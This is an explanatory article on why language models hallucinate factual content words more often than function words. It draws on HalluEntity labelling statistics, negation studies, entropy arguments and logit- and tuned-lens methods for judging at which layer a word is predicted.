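# Why language models get factual content words wrong more often than function words

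## What are function words, content words, layers and hallucinations?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, almost always write grammatical sentences, but some of those sentences contain invented names, dates or numbers, which researchers call hallucinations. Even a true sentence can show where hallucinations can occur. When asked who the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize was, and in which year, LLaMA-7B, a model that Meta released in 2023, answered, "Wole Soyinka was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, in 1986." This is correct, as Soyinka, a playwright, won the literature prize that year. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses the answer to illustrate how a model's predictions take shape.

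### Function words and content words

Five of the thirteen words are function words: *was*, *to*, *in*, and *the* twice. A function word is a grammatical word from a small closed class, such as a determiner, preposition or conjunction. "Closed" means the class rarely gains members. English acquires new nouns all the time but has not had a new article in centuries. The other eight are content words, which include nouns, names, main verbs, adjectives, adverbs and numbers, and carry most of a sentence's information.

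| Word | Class | Already in the question? | A swap and its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wole Soyinka | content (name) | no | *Chinua Achebe*: false |
| was | function (auxiliary) | yes | *were*: bad grammar |
| the (twice) | function (determiner) | yes | *an*: bad grammar |
| first | content (adjective) | yes | *second*: false |
| Nigerian | content (noun) | yes | *Kenyan*: false |
| to | function (particle) | yes | *of*: bad grammar |
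| win | content (verb) | yes | *refuse*: false |
| Nobel Prize | content (name) | yes | *Booker Prize*: false |
| in | function (preposition) | yes | *at*: bad grammar; *before*: false |
| 1986 | content (number) | no | *1987*: false |

In this example, a wrong content word always makes the sentence false, while a wrong function word usually just breaks the grammar. Some function word errors do make it false, such as *before 1986* or *was not*. Some of the gap between the two kinds of word therefore comes from what counts as a factual error, rather than from anything inside the model.

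Some content words are also easy to produce. Ten of the thirteen words already appear in the question, so a model can copy them. Only *Wole*, *Soyinka* and *1986* have to come from what the model learned in training. Chuang and colleagues therefore count *first Nigerian* and *Nobel Prize* as easy, along with the function words.

The boundary between the classes is also less clear than it looks in the table, so two studies of "function words" may well have looked at different words. Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, count every closed-class word except numerals as a function word when they compare languages. For their experiments on English, they also exclude pronouns, among others, which leaves a list of 116 words. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, measure only determiners and adpositions (prepositions,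 plus their counterparts that follow the noun). In languages such as Turkish, word endings express much of what English expresses with separate function words.

### What counts as a hallucination

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the meaning of "hallucination" has changed. The term began in machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. Summarization researchers then applied it to any passage that the source document does not support, even a true one. As models improved, it came to cover fluent text that is wrong about the world.

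These senses can conflict. Suppose a model is given a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, is asked where Holmes lives, and replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination by the summarization standard, because it contradicts the passage, but it is correct by the standard of general question answering. The wide sense is the useful one for names, dates and numbers. In that sense, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement by a model, mainly one that contradicts facts about the world.

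Liu and colleagues' test for hallucination splits an answer into separate claims and checks each against a reference, which can be a document, a database or the real world. The answer contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. A claim that nobody can check counts as unknown. Their example is an answer that says Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature for novels about alienation and surrealism. The description of the novels is fair, but the answer contains a hallucination because Jon Fosse won the prize.

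A hallucination rate is the share of tokens, entities or answers that annotators or a checking program label as hallucinated, and it means little unless the unit is stated. If the Soyinka sentence gave the year as 1987, one of its thirteen words would be wrong, a rate of 8%. The rate would be 50% if we counted claims, since the sentence makes two (who was first, and when), and 100% if we counted whole answers.

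### Tokens and next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024) explain in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* that choosing this vocabulary involves a trade-off, because short strings can combine into any text while long strings let the model process a text in fewer steps. In practice, common words have their own tokens and rarer words are split into several. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of DEEPSEEK, which is split into D, EEP, SEE and K.

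The word *the* is a single token, while *Soyinka* is usually several. How a year is split depends on the tokenizer. GPT-2's vocabulary contains *1986* as one token, whereas LLaMA's tokenizer splits every number into single digits. This complicates the study of word types, because a part of speech (the grammatical class of a word, such as noun or determiner) belongs to a word, but the model predicts tokens.

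The model's one operation is next-token prediction. It takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The surrounding software then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, as *Failure by Interference* (2025) describes, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the separate steps:

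P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. After "the Nobel Prize, in", a good model puts a lot of probability on *1986*. It should also leave some for *literature*, which would continue the sentence just as truthfully. There is often no single correct next token, even when there is a single correct fact.

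The probabilities come from pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters using an enormous body of text. At each position, the algorithm computes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and it changes the parameters to lower the average of these values. This score does not depend on whether the text is true. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, points out that the training text has no labels for true and false statements. Training penalizes a wrong year only because the text contains a different one.

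### Layers

A language model turns input tokens into output probabilities by passing each token's representation through a series of processing steps called layers. LLaMA-7B has 32 of them. This design is called the transformer, and it is the standard architecture for large language models according to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025).

The computation begins with a lookup. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, a vector, and this becomes the starting representation at that token's position in the text. Every layer then makes two additions to it. The first comes from attention, which gathers information from the current position and all earlier ones, weighted by relevance. The second comes from a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position without looking at any other. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction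 in Large Language Models* (2026) has the update in one line, here with the terms spelled out:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector at one position after layer ℓ. Each layer adds to this vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that one layer's results can reach the next, and one position's results can reach another, only through this stream.

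After the last layer, L, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary. That gives every token a score. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum, so that the results are positive and add up to one:

P(next token) = softmax(W · norm(h(L)))

At the bottom of the stack, the vector for the last *in* in the Soyinka sentence represents only that word, which almost anything can follow. Attention then brings in information from the rest of the sentence, including that the prize is the Nobel and the winner is Soyinka. The year isn't in the input, so it has to come from the model's parameters. Gupta and colleagues, relying on earlier research, locate such stored facts in the feed-forward networks of the middle layers.

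All 32 layers run for every token, whether it is *the* or *1986*. When researchers say a word is settled early, they mean that the later layers no longer change which token ranks first. They can observe this with a tool called a lens, which turns an intermediate layer's vector into a provisional prediction. This is possible because the vector has the same number of entries at every layer.

### Common words and rare facts

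Some words are used far more often than others. Gupta and colleagues ran English Wikipedia through the tokenizers of four models (GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B) and ranked the tokens by frequency.

| Tokens by frequency rank | Share of all text |
|---|---|
| 10 most frequent | about 23–25% |
| next 90 | 16–20% |
| next 900 | 16–21% |
| all the rest | 35–40% |

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so about 31,000 of them fall outside the thousand most frequent. An average token from the top ten occurs about two thousand times as often as an average token from those 31,000. The most frequent tokens are largely function words and punctuation marks.

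Yang and colleagues examined 339 grammatically annotated collections of text in 186 languages and found that function words make up a small share of the vocabulary but a disproportionately large share of the running text. The reverse is true of content words, and the pattern is not peculiar to English. The same study found that function words attach to a narrower range of word classes than content words do. For example, an English determiner stands at the start of a noun phrase. Because function words are both frequent and grammatically regular, it is hard to tell which property makes them easy for a model.

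All of that concerns token frequency, which is how often a token occurs in a body of text. Fact frequency is how often the training data state a particular fact, such as one person's birthday. Either can be high when the other is low. *1986* is a common token because it appears in football results, film credits and dates of birth (LLaMA splits numbers into single digits, which are even more common). Very few of those occurrences concern Soyinka's prize. If the question had been about a regional poetry award won that year, the training data might have stated the year of the win once or never, but *1986* would have been just as common a token.

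*Ouagadougou* is a rare word, but it completes a fact found in any atlas, the name of Burkina Faso's capital. Models rarely hallucinate about capitals, and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) links this to every capital appearing repeatedly in the training data. Birthdays vary far more in how often they appear. Einstein's is in many texts, while another person's may appear only once, in an obituary. Fact frequency hardly applies to *the*, because the word does not complete a fact.

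Low fact frequency matters most when the fact can't be worked out from a rule. The sum of two long numbers may be missing from the training data, but it can still be calculated, whereas a person's birthday can't be derived from anything else about them. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) call facts like birthdays arbitrary. They find no statistical reason why pretraining should lead to hallucination about systematic facts such as sums.

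### Two explanations

The depth explanation combines token frequency with the order of the layers. Gupta and colleagues argue that the best available prediction in the first layers is a frequent token, because the vector contains little context and no stored facts. That prediction has a fair chance of being right when the next word is a determiner or a preposition. Predicting a name or a year requires knowledge that Chuang and colleagues think the model may still be adding in the last few layers. This leaves more steps at which the prediction can go wrong.

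The frequency explanation is based on how often facts appear in the training data and does not involve layers. Kalai and Vempala stress that their result does not depend on the transformer design. Grammatical patterns recur in every paragraph of the training data, so a model can learn them almost perfectly. A date that appears only once in that data cannot be inferred from a pattern, so a model that produces a date anyway will often get it wrong.

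## Do models get content words wrong more often than function words?

Both explanations assume that content words go wrong more often than function words. The most direct evidence comes from HalluEntity, a set of ChatGPT biographies with a true or false label on every word. In it, 36.2% of numbers and 11.7% of prepositions are labelled false. However, the labelling rules affect both figures and hide most cases where the preposition itself is wrong.

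### The HalluEntity biographies

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, started from 183 biographies that ChatGPT had written for FActScore, a factuality benchmark from 2023. They dropped ChatGPT's refusals, leaving 157. FActScore splits each biography into short sentences that make one claim each, and records whether the person's Wikipedia page supports it.

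Finally, GPT-4o traced each false claim in the biographies back to particular words, using two worked examples, and Yeh and colleagues checked and corrected its output. One biography contained the sentence "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia." Only the town was wrong, so "Ramos Mejia" was labeled false and the rest of the sentence true.

The dataset's labelled units are called entities, although many are not names or things, and "he", "on" or a comma can be an entity. *Enoki* (2026), a paper on hallucination detection that reuses the dataset, describes the units as entities, predicates and phrase groups. There are 18,785 units, about 120 per biography, with an average length of 1.63 words. Overall, 15% are hallucinated, but the rate varies between biographies. It is below 10% in 54 of them and above 20% in 44.

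For parts of speech, Yeh and colleagues counted single words instead of entities.

| Part of speech | Share of all words | Hallucination rate (per word) |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 4.4% | 36.2% |
| Nouns | 17.5% | 33.6% |
| Proper nouns | 18.3% | 30.9% |
| Adjectives | 7.1% | 28.9% |
| Prepositions | 15.1% | 11.7% |

The rates for content words are about twice the overall 15%, partly because they count words instead of entities. A wrong "Cleveland, Ohio" counts as one false entity but two false words, and the true entities include all the commas and pronouns.

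Content words are false two and a half to three times as often as prepositions. The order among the kinds of content words matters less, because their rates are within eight percentage points of each other and a single wrong date can add several false words. False prepositions still slightly outnumber false numbers (1.8% of all words against 1.6%), because prepositions are more than three times as common as numbers.

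Names of people are an exception, with a rate of only 13.4%, while other kinds of name often exceed 30%. Yeh and colleagues think this is because the prompt asked for the biography of a specific person, so ChatGPT could copy the name. We would expect such a low rate, close to that of prepositions, if content words are easy whenever the model can copy them. The rate for people the prompt didn't mention, such as spouses and colleagues, is probably higher.

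The error rate rises through a sentence, from 9% in the first six words to 25% in the middle and 36% in the last six. This may be the same effect, because English sentences tend to open with something already known ("He was born") and finish with the new detail. *The distribution of information content in English sentences* (2016) found that words are most predictable in the first position, less predictable in the middle and least predictable in the last position. But early mistakes could also cause later ones. In one biography, the false phrase "Ukrainian club" is followed by another, "Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005". The rates by position don't separate these two possibilities.

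### How much of the gap comes from labelling?

Yeh and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to label neutral words such as "he", "in" and "on" as true. When a false claim had no closely matching true claim, GPT-4o had to label the most informative entities in the sentence as false and the rest as true. These entities are nearly always content words. Under these rules, a preposition that stands alone should almost never be labelled false.

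The rate for prepositions is 11.7% instead of zero because some entities are whole phrases. One of the worked examples treats "his roles in soap operas" as a single entity. If that phrase were false, "in" would count as a false word even though nothing is wrong with it. The 11.7% therefore mostly measures how often prepositions appear in false phrases. It includes many correct prepositions and leaves out most of the wrong ones.

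The rates for content words are too high as well. If only the year is wrong in a birth date such as November 21, 1942, the whole date counts as false. A true claim also counts as false if the Wikipedia page doesn't support it. FActScore marks 8.3% of claims as irrelevant, and Yeh and colleagues counted these as false too.

A stricter rule would label as false only the words that must change to make the sentence true. To correct "born in Ramos Mejia", an editor would replace the town and keep "in". Under this rule, most of the prepositions labelled false in HalluEntity would probably be labelled true, while many content words would still be labelled false. HalluEntity's labelling may well understate the gap between content words and prepositions, although it also hides an unknown number of real preposition errors.

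Part of the gap comes from what counts as a factual error, and no labelling rule can remove that part, because a word like "the" has no factual content to check.

### Newer models and stricter labels

The biographies come from a 2023 model, and labels this detailed are scarce for newer models. *CORTEX* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinated tokens, reports finding only one public benchmark for document-based answering with human labels detailed enough for this task, RAGTruth (2024).

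In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) use labels close to the stricter rule. They ran a pilot study on Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025, which had to answer financial questions from supplied documents. Their method extracts each checkable claim, compares it with the documents and marks only the tokens responsible for an error. In the false claim "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", it marks only "11.4%". If it can't isolate the error, it marks the whole claim.

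On average, 2.77% of the tokens in a response were hallucinated. The median was 1.87%, or between five and six tokens in a 300-token answer. One wrong percentage could account for nearly all of them, since Qwen3's tokenizer splits numbers into digits.

Hallucinations were far more common when counted by answer. Li and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question, and 94.7% of these groups contained at least one hallucination. Groups with five or more wrong answers contributed 76.6% of all hallucinations. The errors thus cluster on particular questions, so they are probably not random.

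The drop from 15% to 2.77% doesn't measure progress between 2023 and 2025, because one figure counts entities and the other counts tokens, the labelling rules differ, and answering from a document is a different task from recalling a biography. The pilot study also doesn't break down its results by part of speech, which would be the most direct test of the gap between content and function words.

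Human labellers often mark more than a word or two. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), experts checked 4,000 Arabic answers from Fanar-1-9B-Instruct, a 2025 model, and marked the shortest passage that identified each error. The median passage was six words long, and only 8.1% of the 2,419 passages were a single word. An invented explanation, for example, has no single word that an editor could replace, so it makes little sense to ask which part of speech was wrong.

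Other recent work records which kinds of error are most common:

- Alansari and Luqman (2026), in *HalluScore*, tested 17 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on 827 Arabic questions, many of them selected because they provoke hallucinations. Some answers were right on the main point but added a false detail, and those details were most often numbers and names.
- *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports 59 errors that experts confirmed. Wrong numeric thresholds made up 42.4% of them, and invented attributions 10.2%.
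- Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, labelled long answers from Llama 3.1 and other models. Dates, people and organisations dominate the labelled passages, both true and false.

The result from Obeso and colleagues is weak evidence, because their prompts asked for names, numbers and dates, and their labelling system, a version of Claude with web search, looked for exactly those. The system also made mistakes when they tested it on Wikipedia text with 904 planted errors, catching 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagging 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

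The results are in line with older ones. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024) found that wrong entities made up 48.3% of the errors in answers from ChatGPT and Llama 2. But all of these figures are shares of the errors, and numbers could top such a list simply because the answers contain many numbers. A rate needs the count of correct numbers as well, which HalluEntity provides. Newer models clearly still get names and numbers wrong, but how their rates compare with those for function words is less certain. (Whether the pattern holds in many languages is a separate question.)

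### Function words that carry facts

A few function words affect whether a sentence is true, as *not* and *before* can in the Soyinka sentence. Replacing *some* with *all* also makes a claim stronger. In the cardiology audit, another 23.7% of the errors concerned the strength or logic of a recommendation, which can depend on a word such as *should* or *may*.

Changing one function word can make a true sentence false while leaving it grammatical. For *HalluVerse25*, Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin (2025) had GPT-4 insert relation errors into true sentences. A relation error is a wrong link between things, such as a wrong verb or preposition. In a sentence saying the tide of the war turned "against Japan", GPT-4 changed the phrase to "with Japan". In another, which said the astronaut Alan Bean landed on the Moon "during" the Apollo missions, it changed "during" to "after". Because these errors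 were planted, they don't show how often models make them unprompted.

Errors of this kind are easy to miscount. Obeso and colleagues' system labels a whole phrase when it finds a false relation between real entities, as in "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson". If *never* were the only mistake, the label would still cover more than a dozen words, many of them content words. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) also found that models detect wrong relations less reliably than wrong entities, across tasks and languages, so a model that does the labelling is likely to undercount mistakes in function words.

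Human experts found few false denials in the Arabic answers. Bekhouche and colleagues group false denials with self-contradictions and invalid inferences as logical inconsistency, which makes up 1.1% of the false passages, or about 27. But answers to questions that ask who, when or where seldom need the word *not*, so the models had few chances to get it wrong.

Models have much more trouble reading *not* than these figures suggest. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation, such as "An animal that can fly is a" and "An animal that cannot fly is a". The test was which of two candidate words the model preferred. Accuracy was 92–97% without the negation and 45–58% with it; guessing would give 50%.

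The negation shifted the models' preference towards the right word in at least 95% of the pairs, but often not by enough. Zhou and colleagues traced the problem to attention in the later layers, which promotes words associated with the topic, such as "bird" after "fly". Switching off that attention from the layer that worked best onwards raised accuracy to 64–69%.

The problem persists in models from 2026. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added a negation to questions that models had answered correctly. A model might still answer "Madrid" when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of such cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. Models were more likely to repeat an answer when they had been more confident in it.

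In both experiments, the model gets a content word wrong ("bird" or "Madrid"), although its difficulty is with a function word. A count by part of speech would record these as errors in nouns and names. Misread function words could therefore account for part of the high error rate for content words, though such cases are probably rare in biographies.

Writing *not* correctly seems to be easier, at least when the source text shows whether it is needed. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found that models preserve negation almost perfectly when they translate between most languages. The main exception was negative sentences in Chinese, but a manual check of the translations into English showed that most of the apparent failures were correct translations that used an opposite instead of the function word, such as "unclear" for "not clear".

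How accurately a model reads a negation can depend on whether a prefix or the word *not* expresses it. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy for the two forms on the same content.

None of these studies measures how often *not*, *before* or *all* is wrong when a model writes an ordinary answer from memory. Low error rates are well supported for function words like *the* and *of*, which add no factual claim, but are mostly assumed for the few function words that do add one.

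### The number of plausible alternatives

A third explanation is that more words could plausibly fill a content word's position than a function word's. After "Lagos was the capital", grammar leaves few candidates, and *of* is by far the most likely. After "Soyinka was born in", any town or year would fit, but nearly all would be false, so a model that doesn't know the answer has far more ways to go wrong.

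Entropy measures how spread out the candidates are. *Grammar Specialization through Entropy Thresholds* applies it to the next word, where pᵢ is the probability of candidate i:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

If N candidates are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ N bits, so two candidates give 1 bit and 64 give 6 bits. *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) describes "the", "and" and "is" as low-entropy words, because they are frequent and easy to predict in many contexts.

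The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration. Soyinka was born in Abeokuta in 1934, and Lagos was Nigeria's capital until 1991.

| Text so far | Candidates | Entropy | Chance of a false word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagos was the capital | *of* 90%, *city* 5%, *and* 5% | 0.57 bits | about 0% |
| Soyinka was born in (model knows neither fact) | 32 towns and 32 years, equally likely | 6 bits | 97% |
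| Soyinka was born in (model knows both facts) | *Abeokuta* 49%, *1934* 49%, two wrong answers 1% each | 1.14 bits | 2% |

In the second row, only two of the 64 candidates are true, so a random draw is false 97% of the time. In the third row, the grammar allows just as many words, but the model gives nearly all of them almost no probability. The risk of error depends on how many candidates remain likely after the model applies what it has learned. The third row still has twice the entropy of the first, mainly because there are two true ways to continue, so high entropy does not necessarily mean a high risk of error.

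Wrong answers are usually of the right type, which this explanation predicts because those are the alternatives that fit. *FactNet* (2026) reports that GPT-4o gave wrong answers to 34.2% of English questions about dates and periods. Of GPT-4o's errors on all types of question, 34% confused related entities, 28% swapped one date for another, such as a death date for a birth date, and 24% gave a wrong value in the correct unit. Similarly, Yoon and colleagues found that when negating a question did change a model's answer, the new answer belonged to the same category, such as another city, in 87–98% of cases.

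The explanation also fits the low rate for people's names in HalluEntity, where the prompt usually left one obvious candidate. It gives a reason to expect fewer errors even from function words that carry facts. A model that doesn't know whether an event came before or after a war can guess and be right about half the time, while a guess among 64 equally likely years will be right less than 2% of the time.

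But the number of alternatives only partly explains these errors. There are nearly 200 national capitals and 365 possible birthdays, or 7.6 and 8.5 bits if all are equally likely. A blind guess would almost always fail in both cases, yet models do far better on capitals, which they have usually learned. Having more alternatives makes a guess more likely to be wrong when a model hasn't learned the fact, but it doesn't explain why models learn some facts and not others.

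## How can one tell at which layer a word is predicted?

A language model only produces a prediction after its last layer, so researchers use a tool called a lens to reconstruct what it would have predicted at earlier layers. The two most common lenses, the logit lens and the tuned lens, give conflicting results for the early layers, and the depth explanation relies mainly on the tuned lens.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

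The logit lens, which dates from 2020, skips the remaining layers. It applies the model's final rescaling step and output matrix W to the vector from layer ℓ, as if that layer were the last:

logit lens(ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(h(ℓ)))

This method requires no training, but it assumes that middle layers encode information in the same way as the last layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that this assumption fails for several models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, for example, the top-ranked token was often the one the model had just processed, not a plausible next token.

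Their tuned lens corrects each layer's vector with a matrix A and a vector b before applying the same steps:

tuned lens(ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(A(ℓ) · h(ℓ) + b(ℓ)))

Researchers fit A and b on a large sample of text and leave the model itself unchanged. The fitting minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final prediction p and the lens's prediction q, summed over the vocabulary:

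KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical. The lens is trained to match the model's own final prediction rather than the true next word, so training does not reward it for learning facts that the model lacks.

For example, a model might have a vocabulary of three words, vectors with two entries and no rescaling step. The text so far ends with "the Nobel Prize, in". The rows of W are (1, 0) for *the*, (0, 1) for *1986* and (−1, 0) for *Lagos*. If the final vector is (0, 3), the three scores are 0, 3 and 0, so *1986* has by far the highest score.

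Suppose that layer 10 stores evidence for *1986* in the first entry of its vector, whereas the last layer uses the second. If the vector at layer 10 is (2, 0), the logit lens computes scores of 2, 0 and −2 and ranks *the* first. A tuned lens can learn a matrix A that swaps the entries, which gives (0, 2) and scores of 0, 2 and 0, and so ranks *1986* first.

| Prediction | *the* | *1986* | *Lagos* | KL divergence from the final prediction |
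|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 4.5% | 90.9% | 4.5% | 0 |
| Layer 10, logit lens | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 2.56 bits |
| Layer 10, tuned lens | 10.7% | 78.7% | 10.7% | 0.08 bits |

### First arrival, settling and early exit

Once a lens has produced a prediction for every layer, there are several ways to decide when the word was predicted. Suppose a model with eight layers has these top-ranked tokens:

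| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked token | *the* | *the* | *1986* | *the* | *Lagos* | *1986* | *1986* | *1986* |

The first-arrival layer is the earliest layer at which the model's final prediction ranks first, here layer 3. The settling layer is the layer from which the top-ranked token no longer changes, here layer 6. A token can first reach the top by chance, as it does in this example, while one brief change in the top-ranked token at a late layer can delay settling by many layers. Gupta and colleagues mainly report first arrival, but they found similar patterns when they recorded the last time a token reached first place.

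Early exit means taking an intermediate layer's top-ranked token as the prediction and skipping the remaining layers. The early-exit match rate is the share of tokens for which this prediction is the same as the final layer's. In the example, exiting at layer 3 would give the final prediction, but exiting at layer 4 would not. Gupta and colleagues use the match rate to check their first-arrival results, but they compute both with the same tuned lens, so any bias in the lens would affect both.

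These three measures only consider which token ranks first. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares all the probabilities in a layer's prediction q with those in the final prediction p, by way of their average m:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½(p + q)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence ranges from 0 to log 2, which is 1 bit (*Beyond Entropy*, 2026). In the three-word example, it is 0.58 bits for the logit lens and 0.02 bits for the tuned lens. Chuang and colleagues measured it with a logit lens on the Soyinka sentence and found that it stayed high into the upper layers for the name and the year.

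A high divergence may only mean that the model is growing more confident in a word it already ranks first. If the probability of *1986* rises from 40% to 90%, and the other two words share the rest equally, the divergence between the two predictions is 0.21 bits, even though the top-ranked token stays the same.

Definitions also vary between papers. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines a token's "settling depth" as the first layer at which the divergence falls to a threshold, normally 0.5. A later rise above the threshold doesn't change the settling depth, so the measure is closer to first arrival than to settling.

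### How much the answer depends on the lens

The same word in the same model can appear to be predicted at very different layers, depending on the lens. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that switching from the logit lens to the tuned lens made one computation visible six layers earlier. In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) used the logit lens on six open models and found that tokens settle late in most of them. This could be partly because the logit lens has difficulty with earlier layers.

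Newer lenses also place the same word at different layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates how a small change in a layer's vector would affect the model's present and later output, on average over many texts. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) describes a modified version that reduces the errors that build up when this estimate reaches back to early layers. In a prompt about the country where sushi originated, the modified lens found "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens found it at layer 14. In a prompt about Michael Jordan, they found "basketball" at layers 4 and 20, respectively.

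The layer at which a word appears to be predicted therefore depends partly on the lens. Comparing two kinds of word through the same lens is safer than trusting either layer number alone, as long as the lens's error is similar for both kinds.

The tuned lens can show a word at an earlier layer than the one where the model predicts it. It is trained to match the model's final output, so it may do some of the computation that the model does in later layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to "skip ahead" to the answer on problems with unspoken intermediate steps, and they prefer even the logit lens for such problems.

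A good prediction can also be readable at a layer without the model using it. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes tests on artificial sequences whose true next-token probabilities were known. For models such as Qwen 3.5 9B, the tuned lens's predictions at early-to-middle layers were closer to those probabilities than the models' final predictions were, so the later layers apparently moved away from a better prediction.

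A lens can also make the opposite error and fail to show information that affects the output. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers added a vector representing a task, such as naming a country's capital, to a model's internal state. In one Llama model, this produced the right capital 88% of the time, while the logit lens and a simplified tuned lens were each 5.6% accurate.

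Some evidence supports the tuned lens. Belrose and colleagues erased the features that most affected the lens's predictions and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, so the lens largely used features that the model also uses. In another test, on a smaller Pythia model, the changes in the lens and the model agreed less at early layers than at late ones.

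They also compared the layer at which the prediction for each multiple-choice question settled with how late in training Pythia 12B had learned that question. With the tuned lens, predictions for questions learned later tended to settle at later layers on all 11 tasks with reported correlations, which ranged from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens, two of the correlations were negative. The settling layer found with the tuned lens therefore seems to reflect difficulty, at least for whole questions.

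### Do early layers really guess frequent words?

Gupta and colleagues use the tuned lens to argue that models begin by guessing frequent words. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens make up more than 75% of the top-ranked guesses, compared with about a third of the final predictions. With the logit lens, most early guesses are tokens outside the thousand most frequent.

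Gupta and colleagues dismiss the logit lens result because the lens decodes early layers poorly. A meaningless reading would usually be a rare token, because there are tens of thousands of them. This is a good reason to distrust the logit lens, but it doesn't show that the tuned lens is right.

There is a simple way for the tuned lens to produce frequent words whatever the model is doing. Suppose a layer's vector contained no information about the text. The lens would then have to give the same prediction q for every text, and its training would choose the q with the lowest average divergence from the model's final predictions. That average splits into two parts:

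average of KL(p ‖ q) = average of KL(p ‖ p̄) + KL(p̄ ‖ q)

Here p̄ is the model's final prediction averaged over all the texts. Only KL(p̄ ‖ q) depends on the lens, and it is zero when q equals p̄. The best lens therefore outputs p̄, or comes as close to it as the output matrix allows. The vector b can do this without any information from the layer.

| Prediction | *the* | *1986* | *Lagos* |
|---|---|---|---|
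| Final layer, text 1 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Final layer, text 2 | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| Final layer, text 3 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Lens with no information, every text | 50% | 33% | 17% |

In this invented example, the lens ranks *the* first at layer 1 for all three texts. Whenever the final prediction is also *the*, its first-arrival layer is layer 1 and an early exit there matches the final prediction, even though layer 1 has contributed nothing. *1986* can't rank first until a layer contains real information. Both measures would therefore show a gap between frequent and rare words even if the model worked out both at the same depth.

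In a real model, first-layer vectors represent at least the current token, so the best lens outputs the average final prediction for texts with similar vectors. This might be *States* after *United*, but a frequent word after most other tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, when the first-layer guess is one of the ten most frequent tokens, it matches the final layer's prediction about 20% of the time, which is probably better than blind guessing.

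The documentation for the *Tuned Lens* software describes the lens's output as the best prediction that can be made from a layer's state, which is different from a prediction the model has made. Even if a frequent word is the best early guess, as Gupta and colleagues argue, pretraining scores only the last layer's output, so the first layer doesn't have to contain a guess.

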